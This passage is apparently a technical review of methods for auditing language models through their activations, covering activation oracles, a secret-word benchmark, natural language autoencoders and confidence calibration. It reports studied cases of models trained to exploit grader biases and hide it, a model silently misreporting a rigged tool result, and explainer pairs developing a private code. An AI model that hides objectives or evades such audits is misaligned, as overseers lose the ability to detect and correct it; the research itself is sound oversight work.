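The secret-word benchmark largely avoids both problems. All 20 targets get the same prompts, so an oracle that relied only on reconstructed text or its own training couldn't exceed 5% accuracy, the limit when no activations are injected. Torrielli and colleagues derived this limit by reasoning and did not run the oracles without activations, but the argument doesn't require a measurement.

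The limit applies only to the average over all words, so an oracle that always answered "moon" would still be right for every sample from the "moon" target. Such a habit cannot explain the 83% accuracy on "moon" for Qwen3-8B, because only about 2% of the incorrect free-text answers (roughly 70) name any of the 20 words. Even if all of those were "moon", the oracle would be giving that answer for fewer than 2% of the samples from other targets. Forced choice lacks this safeguard because all of its errors name a word on the list, and a bias toward one word could raise that word's confidence for every target.

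Text inversion can still cause errors on the benchmark. Torrielli and colleagues divide the incorrect free-text answers into three groups:

- Copies of the oracle's question, such as "secret" or "word".
- Copies of the context prompt, such as "password", where the word isn't also in the question. They treat these as text inversion.
- All other errors.

The grouping is based only on the answer word, so it can't show how the oracle produced it. "Password" is a natural guess for a secret word, and an oracle might write it without having reconstructed anything. The other errors include some near misses, such as "fire" for "flame" and "sky" for "cloud" on Qwen3-8B, which still give the auditor some information about the target.

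Copied answers usually have lower sampling agreement than correct ones, so agreement helps somewhat to tell them apart on this task. How well answer probability does this depends on the oracle. Its overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for separating each of the three groups of errors from the correct answers, weighted by each group's share of the errors. On Gemma-2-9B, the overall AUROC is only 0.67, so the AUROC for at least one group must be 0.67 or lower. On the other three oracles, the overall AUROC is between 0.84 and 0.91.

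This protection may not carry over to an audit. In the secret-word experiment, copying from the text gives a wrong answer, and a real trace of the secret word keeps confidence in that answer low. If the target has no clear answer to the auditor's question, there may be nothing to lower confidence in a plausible answer copied from the text.

### Controls

An auditor can change the oracle's input to check what a confident answer depends on. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the workshop version of the tests by Jakkli and colleagues, recommends running every oracle without activations as a standard check. If "blue" makes up 18 of 20 replies with the activations and 17 of 20 without them, the 90% agreement provides almost no information about the target model. If "blue" appears only once without them, the activations are responsible for the answer.

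So far, researchers have tried running the oracle without injected activations on the three censored topics, but not on the benchmark's confidence scores. This test can expose answers that come from the oracle's training or the question, but it can't detect text inversion, because removing the activations also removes the text they encode. The oracle's training always included an injection, so its behavior without one may also be unrepresentative.

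Swapping in another model's activations is a stronger control. The auditor runs the same prompt through the original chat model, injects those activations instead, and asks the same question. The text is identical in both runs, so neither text inversion nor the oracle's own knowledge can explain a large difference in confidence. The benchmark already works this way, using the same prompts for each of its twenty targets.

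For a state that varies from prompt to prompt, such as a suspicion of being tested, the auditor can keep the model and swap the context. The test with missing facts did this, and Bauer and colleagues' evaluation suite includes a similar test, which gives the oracle the same tokens from different contexts and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. Their improved oracles scored substantially higher on it than oracles trained with the original recipe, so insensitivity to context seems to be at least partly a training problem. Bauer and colleagues also tried rewarding oracles for passing such a swap test and for meeting other criteria, such as specificity, which improved some results and worsened others.

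A changed answer may still be wrong, because the oracle might respond to artificial traces of fine-tuning without identifying what the target learned. The comparison also requires access to the original chat model, which an outside auditor may not have.

The remaining control is a reader that sees only the text. It needs all the text that could have influenced the activations, since even the last token's activation can contain information from much earlier. In the backtracking tests, a language model got 0 of 181 cases right when given only the recorded tokens, and 51 when also given the user's prompt. The oracle did better than both, but comparing it only with the first result would have greatly exaggerated its advantage.

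Bauer and colleagues compared an original oracle for Qwen3-8B with a text-only reader that had the full context, also on backtracking. With only the last token's activation, the oracle's answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness. With activations from the last 20 tokens, the oracle and the reader scored about the same. With 50, the oracle averaged 2.10 and outperformed the reader. The benchmark gives its oracles activations from ten tokens.

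An ordinary reader might do worse simply because it wasn't trained on such questions, so Bauer and colleagues also trained a model on the oracle's tasks with text in place of activations. This model performed about as well as the oracle, but they ran the experiment only once, early in the project, and don't consider it strong evidence.

If a text-only reader gives the same answer with the same confidence, the auditor can't tell whether the oracle read the target's state, and has learned nothing that the text didn't already show. Knowing that a particular activation contains some piece of information can still be useful, as Bauer and colleagues note. But an auditor looking for something the target doesn't write should give most weight to answers that are confident when the reader has the target's activations but not when it has only the text.

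## Confidence in long explanations that make many claims

Confidence scores work well for secret words because an answer like "blue" is either right or wrong. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in a paragraph, which can be partly right. In an example from *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the source text explains that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's explanation was right that the text states someone's real name, but all three names it offered were wrong.

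A single confidence score doesn't work for an explanation that makes many claims. Suppose an explanation makes ten claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so using that as the score would make the explanation look unreliable even though most of its claims are true. The average, 90%, wouldn't show which claim is false, and that could be the only one an auditor cares about, such as a claim that the model suspects it is being tested.

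### The reconstruction score

NLA training produces a score for every explanation without any labels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the target model, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. For the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a model would be thinking about at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

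In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation and gets a higher reward for those that give the reconstructor a smaller squared error. The reconstructor keeps learning from the same explanations. A penalty for moving too far from the warm-start model keeps the text readable.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

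FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is an activation rescaled to length one, ĥ is its reconstruction, h̄ is the mean activation, and E is the average over a set of texts. If the average squared error is 0.18 and the average squared distance from the mean is 0.60, the FVE is 1 − 0.18/0.60, or 0.70. The FVE is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the mean.

The FVE of the Claude NLAs rose from about 0.3–0.4 after the warm start to 0.6–0.8. Their explanations also became more informative over training, as measured by tests with known answers. Together, these results could lead readers to assume that an explanation is true because it gives good reconstruction.

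FVE depends on how varied the texts are. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought* tested open NLAs for three models on versions of one math problem that differed only in the price of a can of soup. For all three, predicting the average activation across these versions gave a smaller error than using the NLA, so the FVE on this set was below zero. With the error of 0.18 from the example, FVE would be negative whenever the activations' average squared distance from their mean was less than 0.18. An NLA can reconstruct activations from varied web text well and still be too imprecise to distinguish one number from another.

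### How many claims the source text supports

Lek and colleagues checked the claims made by four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model judge read the source text and the explanation, split the explanation into separate claims, and labeled each one as supported, contradicted or unsupported. It had to quote the source to label a claim supported or contradicted. In a separate test, the judge saw only the explanation and answered questions about the source, such as its topic, tense or language. It also had to pick the text's true continuation from ten options.

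| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Questions answered correctly | Continuation picked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 79% | 98% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83% | 85% | 97% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76% | 86% | 98% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76% | 83% | 99% |

Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs for three models and tracked them during training. FVE and a confabulation index rose together, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because both quantities tend to rise during training, which produces a high correlation even if neither causes the other, and because half of the index measures writing defects rather than false claims. But the share of unsupported claims also rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly flat rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs, although the rate should have fallen if reconstruction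 rewarded truth.

A claim that the source text doesn't support can still be correct, because an activation can represent something the text never mentions. If an NLA's explanation of a secret-word target included the claim that the text was about the color blue, the judge would label that claim unsupported, even though it would reveal what an auditor wanted to know. Conversely, a supported claim may only repeat what the auditor could have read in the text. The judge also skips claims about the model's hidden computation and predictions of future text, so the 76% to 93% figures don't cover the claims that matter most in an audit. Still, most of the unsupported claims are probably invented, since the sources are ordinary texts and many of the claims are about names and quotations.

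### Which claims the reconstruction depends on

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, asks whether a false claim would lower the reconstruction score at all. The score is a cosine similarity, rescaled so that 0 is the level for mismatched activations and 1 is perfect:

r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

To test a claim, a language model replaces it with a false alternative, for instance by changing one king's name to another's, and leaves the rest of the explanation unchanged. The reconstructor then processes the edited explanation. If r falls by more than a threshold, the claim is grounded, meaning the reconstruction depends on it.

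Dingeto applied this test to 1,517 specific claims from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The explanations had an average score of 0.84, but only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, compared with 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. The editing model used for the final results made valid edits 99% of the time. A different model did so only 68% of the time and often rewrote the surrounding text as well, which inflated the apparent grounding about sevenfold.

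The 2% is a lower bound because reconstruction is not very sensitive to individual claims. In a related control, the score detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the flip test missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5%, which is still small.

The score depends mainly on the gist. Paraphrasing the explanations lowered it only from 0.84 to 0.75, while masking their content words lowered it to 0.04. Many of the specific facts may not be in the activation, since linear probes recovered them only about a third as well as they recovered the gist.

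A claim can also be grounded but false. Dingeto trained small models on artificial stories, where every fact is known, and then trained NLAs on the models. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, but the explanation put her at a market with a mirror. It scored 0.94. Changing "market" or "mirror" lowered the score by about 0.1, while changing "Mia", the one correct detail of the three, lowered it by only 0.01.

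The verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code, in which false words carried information that only this pair could use. Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. An independently trained reconstructor revealed them, because its output still depended on true words but seldom on the false ones.

Two further experiments give reason to doubt that a high score is evidence of truth. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) warm-started one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on Claude's ordinary guesses and another on guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. After training, their FVEs were similar (0.70 and 0.68), but 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausibly described the text, compared with 0.7% of the second's. Even the first NLA's share had fallen during training, from 21% after the warm start.

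The few true parts may be enough for reconstruction. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when everything else was false. The final paragraphs of Claude's guesses describe the end of the text, and an NLA that started from only those paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67.

In the other experiment, from *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw only the statement of a math problem and invented explanations of the activation. The best of ten invented explanations reconstructed the activation as well as the NLA's own explanation did, although a single one usually did worse. An explanation can therefore score well on reconstruction even if it contains nothing about how the model tried to solve the problem.

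### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that this weakness follows from what reconstruction tests. In their example, an explanation lists apologetic words that trigger the activation, such as "sorry", and then interprets the activation as a decision to break bad news gently. The list may be enough to identify the activation. If so, deleting the interpretation or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would barely change the score. The score therefore offers no support for the interpretation, which is the part an auditor wants to know.

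Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found evidence to the contrary. Deleting a single true claim from an explanation hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so the reconstructor does partly distinguish between them. They consider this only a weak check on any one claim because the pattern is noisy. Šekrst and Geld point out that deleting false claims related to the text also hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones, as expected if the score rewarded closeness to the right topic. True claims would then matter most because they tend to be closest.

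All the deleted claims were about the text, so the experiment can't show whether reconstruction supports claims about what a model is doing or why. Dingeto's flip test also covers specific facts rather than motives. A claim about a motive may affect the reconstruction more than a name does, as the switch from "reward" to "penalty" in the earlier steering experiment suggests, but that effect wouldn't make the claim true.

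Šekrst and Geld propose separating the two parts of an explanation and treating every claim about an activation's role as a hypothesis until an intervention confirms it. The auditor would first edit the claim. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score doesn't support the claim. Otherwise, the auditor can steer the target with the difference between the two reconstructions, as in the rabbit and mouse test, and see whether the target's behavior changes as the claim predicts. If claims about motives were grounded as rarely as the specific facts in Dingeto's test, nearly all of them would fail the first step.

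They also want each NLA's error rate on checkable claims to be reported, as a minimum estimate of its error rate on claims that nobody can check. This is a sensible default for an auditor, but it assumes that uncheckable claims are wrong at least as often as checkable ones, and the two kinds may fail for different reasons.

### Useful explanations with false details

The high accuracy on questions about the source shows that explanations full of false claims can still contain real information. Many of the questions need only the gist, which can be right even when the details are wrong. For example, an explanation with three invented names for Jonn Hart still shows that the text is about a person's name.

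Some of the information in the explanations is more specific than the topic. Lek and colleagues paired similar texts that give opposite answers to a question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They measured the probability that the judge gave to the right answer when it read the right text's explanation, and divided it by the probability when it read the other text's explanation. The ratio was typically between 3 and 11 after a few hundred training steps. Most of this came from the other text's explanation misleading the judge. The right explanation raised the probability of the correct answer by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6 compared with no explanation.

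Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read explanations for recurring themes and then look for evidence outside the explanations. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the explanations kept mentioning Russian well before the reply began. Across five such transcripts, the explanations repeatedly named the language the model was about to use and almost never named other foreign languages. The team therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

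NLAs also helped in a test where an AI agent had to find out why a model misbehaved. The model had learned to exploit the known biases of the system that graded its answers, and to hide this. Agents with an NLA could find the cause without access to the model's training data.

Claims about themes are more reliable than claims about details, but they still need checking. Zhang and Turner report that 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of its claims about details. Its FVE was 0.61, which is lower than the FVE of Zhang and Turner's own NLA, even though their NLA was much less accurate.

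### Counting support for each claim

An auditor can extend sampling agreement to long explanations by applying it to claims instead of whole answers. The verbalizer first writes one explanation, and a language model splits it into separate claims. The verbalizer then writes n more explanations of the same activation, and the language model checks which of them support each claim:

support for claim c = (number of explanations that support c) / n

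Here is an invented case with ten further explanations of an activation from a text on Korean history:

| Claim in the first explanation | Support | Contradict | Don't mention | Support score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text is about the Joseon dynasty | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| It names a king | 7 | 0 | 3 | 0.7 |
| The king is Jungjong | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.3 |
| It quotes a minister's letter | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0.1 |

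If none of the ten explanations makes all four claims, agreement on the whole paragraph is zero. The separate scores are more useful because the auditor could use them to keep the claim about the dynasty, treat the one about the king as a lead to check, and ignore the ones about the name and the letter.

An NLA explanation has room for only a few points, so omitting a claim isn't the same as contradicting it. Counting only the explanations that address a claim would raise the score for Jungjong from 0.3 to 3/7, or 0.43, but it would also give the letter a perfect score from a single mention. It is safer to report how many explanations support each claim, how many contradict it and how many omit it.

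The method also favors vague claims. Every explanation that names Jungjong also supports the claim that the text names a king, so the vaguer claim can never score lower. A claim may therefore score high partly because it is vague, so auditors should compare claims that are about equally specific.

Recurring claims can still be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that an explanation of a text about a dynasty may wrongly claim that the text mentions a particular king. If the verbalizer tends to mention a king when explaining any such text, the claim that the text names one would get a high score whether or not it was true. A private code could cause the same problem, because training rewards the verbalizer for using the same false words whenever they help the reconstructor.

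Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a closely related signal. They ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token also appeared at the earlier positions. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. This supports their practice of trusting repeated claims more, but doesn't give the probability that a claim with a given number of repetitions is true. Like the deletion test, this test covers only claims about the text.

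Sampling again from one activation varies only the verbalizer's choice of words, whereas moving to another token also changes the activation. Repetition across tokens is therefore stronger evidence in some ways, but requiring it can exclude a state that lasts only briefly. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to report the result of a calculation from a tool, which researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so a filter that kept only claims repeated across tokens would have removed those references.

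The opposite rule, accepting a claim that appears in any explanation, creates false alarms. To measure whether a model suspects a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sample 50 tokens from a transcript and flag it if any of the 50 explanations mentions an evaluation. If each explanation had an independent 1% chance of mentioning one by mistake, the rule would flag 39% of harmless transcripts. The actual rate on ordinary coding transcripts was 4% (two of 50 transcripts, both about designing evaluations). The team still warns that these percentages aren't calibrated and should only be used to compare sets of transcripts.

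Picking the best whole explanation helped very little when Dingeto used a judge of truth to choose among five, as the share of false claims fell only from 75% to 69%. Counting support for each claim might do better, because researchers could keep one true claim and discard the rest of the paragraph. To test this, they could calculate each claim's support over twenty explanations, label the claims with the source-support judge from Lek and colleagues, and measure the calibration and AUROC of the support scores separately for themes, names and details.

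### Changing the training reward

Lek and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of false claims during training. They show that standard NLA training can fail to reward true information even if the reconstructor is perfect. An explanation usually fits many activations, and the reconstructor has to produce a single vector. If μ is the mean of the activations that fit, and all vectors have length one, the lowest possible average squared error is

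2 − 2‖μ‖

So only the mean matters. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. An explanation that correctly describes it as horizontal rules out half of the possibilities, but right and left cancel out, so the mean μ is still zero. The error stays at 2, and the explanation gets no credit.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to the activation and trains the reconstructor to remove it with the help of the explanation. If the noisy vector lies between "right" and "up", knowing that the activation is horizontal rules out "up" and makes the original easier to recover. The reward combines the errors over many noise levels, so it favors the correct explanation in this case.

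| Target model | Unsupported claims, standard NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Questions answered correctly, standard and Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 72% | 80%, 80% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78% | 61% | 84%, 84% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81% | 73% | 78%, 78% |

Flow-NLA makes fewer unsupported claims and answers questions about the source just as well. On two of the three models, its explanations became slightly less useful for predicting whether the target would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, while on the third they became slightly more useful. More than 60% of the claims are still unsupported, and the new reward is still higher for any wording that helps recover the activation, even if it is false. With either method, an auditor would need a separate confidence estimate for each claim.

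### Probes as a check on claims

A probe can check a claim against the activation without relying on the explanation's wording. Dingeto tested this on Pythia-160M, a small language model, with claims about which words had recently appeared in the text. One version of the model had extra training that kept 64 chosen words easy for a linear probe to detect. For that version, a new probe ranked the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 for a model without the extra training. The extra training did little or no measurable harm to the model's ability to predict text.

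The difference between the two models was larger when Dingeto edited the explanations to deceive the auditor. Each edit replaced a true word with the false word that kept the reconstruction score highest. These edits avoided about 87% of the drop in score that a random false word caused. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.95 on the specially trained model, but only 0.51 on the ordinary one.

This protection covers only the chosen words. For other words, with random false replacements, the AUROC was 0.66 on the specially trained model and 0.70 on the ordinary one. Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the extra objective. A developer could use this method for a concern known in advance, but an outside auditor can't add it to a finished model or use it to check a motive that nobody thought to include. Even a correct probe shows only that the information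 is present, not that the model uses it.

### Example texts that the target model can verify

Another approach avoids descriptions altogether. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a model to write texts that produce a given activation. They call it a maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM). To check a text, the auditor runs it through the target model and measures the highest cosine similarity between the given vector v and the activation hₜ at any token t:

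score = maxₜ cos(v, hₜ)

The target model provides this score, so no separate reconstructor can learn a private code. The MAEM works for any direction in activation space, including steering vectors. In one test, a language model read eight texts from the MAEM and chose the concept behind a steering vector from ten options. It was right 95.8% of the time with these texts, 92.8% with NLA explanations, and 61.4% with the best matches from a search through 10 million tokens of ordinary text.

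But an example text contains no claim about what an activation means, so someone still has to infer what the texts have in common, and that inference can be wrong even when every text has a high score. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues had a language model describe sparse autoencoder features, its descriptions were worse when based on MAEM texts than when based on ordinary text from the search.

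The method can also miss the secret. The team trained small adapters that made a model produce particular phrases after a trigger. The MAEM then wrote texts from the direction that detects the trigger. Of these, 69% named triggers such as "Norway", but none named a three-digit code. The 69% counts only whichever sign of the direction best revealed the known answer, and the figure falls to 35% with both signs included.

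An explanation may score perfectly on an ordinary activation without telling us anything new. The original text always reproduces its own activation exactly, so a MAEM that returned the prompt "Hint me" for a secret-word target would pass the check without revealing the word. A more promising input is the difference between the altered and original models' activations on the same prompt, which De Schamphelaere and colleagues also used in their trigger experiments. Using the difference should remove most of the effect of the shared text, as in the control that swaps in another model's activations.

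## Which signal an auditor can use, and how

The best evidence for choosing a signal comes from one-word answers, because Torrielli and colleagues measured all the signals on the same oracles with the same secret words. The ranges in this table run from the lowest to the highest value across the four oracles:

| Signal | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Generations | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
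| Forced choice | 53–65% | 0.078–0.131 | 0.922–0.959 | None, but a score for each candidate | List of candidates, oracle's probabilities |
| Answer probability | 22–43% | 0.037–0.255 | 0.666–0.905 | 1 | Oracle's probabilities |
| Sampling agreement, T = 1.0 | 22–43% | 0.057–0.177 | 0.724–0.887 | 20 | Only the replies |
| Sampling agreement, best T | 17–42% | 0.040–0.117 | 0.743–0.876 | 20 | Known secrets to choose T |
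| Label scoring, "very high" | 22–43% | 0.069–0.425 | 0.635–0.813 | 1, plus a score for each label | Oracle's probabilities |
| Written confidence | 22–43% | 0.562–0.783 | 0.404–0.531 | 2 | Only the replies |
| Injection sensitivity | 21–43% | 0.404–0.649 | 0.495–0.763 | 5 | Control of the injection strength |

### Is the order the same on every oracle?

Torrielli and colleagues write that their five main methods (all the signals in the table except injection sensitivity) rank in the same order on all four oracles, and they treat this order as a property of the methods. For AUROC, the order is mostly the same. At the default temperature, forced choice is first, label scoring fourth and written confidence last on every oracle, while answer probability and sampling agreement switch between second and third. Tuning can change the order further. On Qwen3.6-27B, sampling agreement is best calibrated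 at T = 2.0, but its AUROC at that temperature is 0.770, slightly below label scoring's 0.778.

The calibration ranking of the five signals depends on the oracle. Sampling agreement has the lowest ECE on Qwen3-8B, answer probability on Gemma-2-9B, and label scoring on the two 27B oracles. On Qwen3-8B, label scoring is second worst, with an ECE of 0.425. Only forced choice and written confidence have the same rank on every oracle. Forced choice is second at the default temperature, and written confidence is always last.

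Written confidence does not always have the lowest AUROC when steering-based readouts are included. On Gemma-2-9B, injection sensitivity has an AUROC of 0.495 and written confidence has 0.500, though both are no better than guessing.

An auditor with a fifth oracle of the same kind can therefore expect forced choice to rank answers best and written confidence to be useless. These results don't predict which of the other signals will be best calibrated, so Torrielli and colleagues compare the methods by their highest ECE on any oracle. Tuned agreement has the lowest at 0.117, but forced choice is close at 0.131, and each figure comes from a single oracle.

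### When the auditor has a list of candidates

Torrielli and colleagues recommend forced choice whenever the auditor can list the possible answers, with or without labeled data. The results on their task clearly support this, since forced choice gives the most correct answers and the best ranking. It also takes little compute. If every candidate is a single token, one pass through the oracle gives all their probabilities. Longer candidates need a pass each, but the oracle doesn't have to generate any text.

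The recommendation assumes that the right answer is on the list and that the activations contain it. A question can still be hard when the list is short. When Donnelly and colleagues compared the oracle's preference for "evaluation" or "deployment", the best median AUROC was 0.632.

An auditor without a list of candidate answers could make one by sampling the oracle's replies and then scoring every word in them. On the benchmark, this list would omit the secret word in 44% to 64% of samples, because none of the twenty replies contains it. A list from another source, such as hidden behaviors researchers have found in earlier models, would avoid this problem but omit anything new.

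### Recalibration with labeled answers

For free text with labeled data, Torrielli and colleagues recommend either agreement at a tuned temperature or a recalibrated answer probability. Five known words were enough to tune the temperature. Recalibration uses labeled answers to fit a function that turns a raw confidence c into a corrected one, c′. The benchmark compares four ways to do this, three of which use the logit of the confidence, ln(c / (1 − c)). The logit is 0 at c = 0.5, positive above it and negative below.

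Temperature scaling divides the logit by one number:

logit(c′) = logit(c) / T

This T applies to finished scores and is separate from the sampling temperature. Platt scaling has two numbers, a slope and an offset:

logit(c′) = a · logit(c) + b

Beta calibration has three, which lets it correct high and low confidences by different amounts:

logit(c′) = a · ln c − b · ln(1 − c) + k

If a and b are equal, this is the same as Platt scaling. Isotonic regression fits the best function that never decreases, usually a step function, without assuming a formula.

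Suppose answers given with 20% confidence are right 40% of the time, and answers given with 50% confidence are right 70% of the time. Platt scaling corrects both with a = 0.90 and b = 0.85. Temperature scaling can correct the first but not the second, because it divides the logit by T, and the logit of 50% is 0. Dividing by T also can't change the logit's sign, so temperature scaling can never lower a confidence of 100% below 50%. On Gemma-2-9B, where the oracle writes "100" almost every time, written confidence had an ECE of 0.46 after temperature scaling and 0.01 after Platt scaling.

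None of this improves the ranking. With positive slopes, the three formulas keep the answers in the same order, and isotonic regression can only merge neighboring scores into ties. A negative slope would reverse the order, which would help only a score like the written confidence on Qwen3.6-27B. Once labels exist, the choice between signals should therefore depend mainly on AUROC. Answer probability has nearly as high an AUROC as sampling agreement on three of the oracles, and it takes one generation instead of twenty. On Gemma-2-9B, its AUROC is 0.666, compared with 0.724 for agreement.

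### Unseen words

Torrielli and colleagues tested recalibration in two ways. In the random split, they fitted each method on half of the 6,000 samples and tested it on the other half. Platt scaling brought all five main methods to an ECE between 0.009 and 0.041 on every oracle. But both halves contain samples from all twenty words, so each method was fitted with labels for every word in the test.

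In the split by word, they fitted on ten words and tested on the other ten. Each cell in this table gives the ECE on the test words before and after Platt scaling:

| Signal | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 0.076, 0.040 | 0.088, 0.036 | 0.122, 0.097 | 0.128, 0.016 |
| Answer probability | 0.172, 0.128 | 0.142, 0.030 | 0.072, 0.101 | 0.184, 0.040 |
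| Sampling agreement, T = 1.0 | 0.061, 0.094 | 0.145, 0.012 | 0.225, 0.099 | 0.123, 0.035 |
| Label scoring | 0.525, 0.152 | 0.084, 0.057 | 0.243, 0.128 | 0.081, 0.085 |
| Written confidence | 0.691, 0.219 | 0.740, 0.035 | 0.852, 0.139 | 0.512, 0.110 |

On Qwen3-8B, Platt scaling brings the ECE of answer probability to 0.018 in the random split but only to 0.128 on unseen words. On unseen words, it raises the ECE of sampling agreement from 0.061 to 0.094, so an auditor would have done better to use agreement without scaling.

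The written-confidence row helps explain why. Because the written number is almost constant, Platt scaling turns it into the oracle's accuracy on the ten training words. Its ECE afterwards is therefore roughly the difference in accuracy between the training and test words. On Qwen3-8B, the figures imply an accuracy of about 52% on the training words and 31% on the test words. Platt scaling probably raised the agreement scores to suit the easier training words, which made the scores too high for the harder test words. On Qwen3.6-27B, the two sets were about equally hard, and every signal transferred well.

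Each oracle had only one split by word. Only about one random split in fifty would be as uneven as the one tested, judging by how much accuracy varies between words on Qwen3-8B. So 0.128 probably overstates the usual loss when both sets are common nouns.

Forced choice transferred most reliably. All four recalibration methods lowered its ECE on unseen words on all four oracles. Its scores may already reflect how hard each word is and so depend less on the average accuracy of the training words. Temperature scaling has the advantage that it can't simply learn that average, because it has no offset. On Qwen3-8B, it lowered the ECE of agreement on unseen words from 0.061 to 0.033, while the other three methods raised it. It didn't help answer probability, whose ECE went from 0.172 to 0.180.

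### From invented secrets to real audits

If labels from ten common nouns don't fully transfer to ten others, labels from invented secrets are a weak basis for stating the probability that an oracle has found a hidden motive. In the benchmark, the questions to the oracle, the context prompts and the training of the targets stayed the same for both sets of words, but all three would differ in a real audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that even simple rewordings of questions shifted evaluation scores by about 10% for the question-answering oracles they trained.

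Changes in software can have a similar effect. Torrielli and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B with a newer implementation of attention, the operation that lets a model combine information from different tokens. The recorded activations had a cosine similarity of only 0.87 to 0.97 with those from the reference implementation, where 1 means identical directions. The generated text was the same, so an auditor who looked only at the text would have missed the change. The researchers ran all their experiments on the reference implementation. An auditor should likewise use the same code for the labeled tests and the audit.

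An auditor can still use labels from invented secrets to choose a signal, a sampling temperature and a layer to read, and to check whether the oracle works at all.

Labels that resemble the suspected problem would be better, but they take a lot of work to produce. Training one secret-word target for the larger models takes about two hours on a single Nvidia B200 GPU, so five known words take about ten hours. A hidden objective takes far more work. The target in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' auditing test was first trained on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of grading systems, then trained to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. The result is one target with one secret. Asking about that secret in hundreds of ways would produce many labels, but they would all share the target's peculiarities, just as the 300 samples for each secret word share the peculiarities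 of theirs.

### When the auditor has neither

An auditor looking for an unknown objective has no list of candidates and no labeled examples. Torrielli and colleagues call this the hardest case and the most important one for auditing. They recommend agreement at T = 1.0 as the most reliable confidence signal, but note that a good ranking matters more than exact probabilities because the auditor will check the most confident answers by hand. Agreement and answer probability both rank answers without labels, with an AUROC above 0.66 on every oracle.

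The first recommendation is based on agreement having the lowest worst-case ECE among the free-text signals. This is a reasonable way to choose a default, but 75% agreement doesn't mean a 75% probability of being right.

The advice about ranking is more useful, though the AUROCs probably overstate how much the signals would help an auditor. Ranking wrong answers like "secret" below the correct ones raises a signal's AUROC, but an auditor would quickly discard such answers without the signal. The difficult errors in a real audit would be plausible and specific, and the benchmark contains few of those.

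Neither signal is clearly better for ranking. Agreement has a slightly higher AUROC on average across the four oracles (0.82 against 0.81) and a better worst case, but it takes twenty times as many generations. With twenty replies, it has at most twenty different values, so a long list of readouts will contain many ties. Answer probability can break these ties, but it gives lower scores to long answers and rare wordings.

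An auditor could combine answer probability with sampling to reduce computation. Suppose there are 1,000 readouts. Sampling each one twenty times takes 20,000 generations. The auditor could instead generate one answer for each, keep the 100 with the highest answer probability, and sample only those twenty times, for a total of 3,000 generations. The first step might discard a correct answer with unusual wording. Torrielli and colleagues did not test this combination, but it would be easy to try on their saved answers.

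The extra samples take less compute than they might seem to, because the auditor has to record the target's activations only once and the oracle's replies are short. Bauer and colleagues recommend filtering by agreement whenever an auditor uses an oracle to find specific facts. They also found that hallucinations fell roughly in proportion to the number of token positions they gave the oracle. An auditor with a limited budget might therefore do better to give the oracle more positions before taking more samples.

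### What a score means when fewer answers are right

A calibrated score can become badly wrong when the share of correct answers changes. For example, a score of 80% that is calibrated on a test where 40% of the oracle's answers are right may be much too high when an auditor uses the oracle on questions where only 5% are right.

The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. On the test, a score of 80% means odds of 4, while the odds for an average answer are 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. The score therefore multiplies the odds by 6. In the audit, the odds for an average answer are 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 6 gives 0.32, which is a probability of 24%. In general,

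new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

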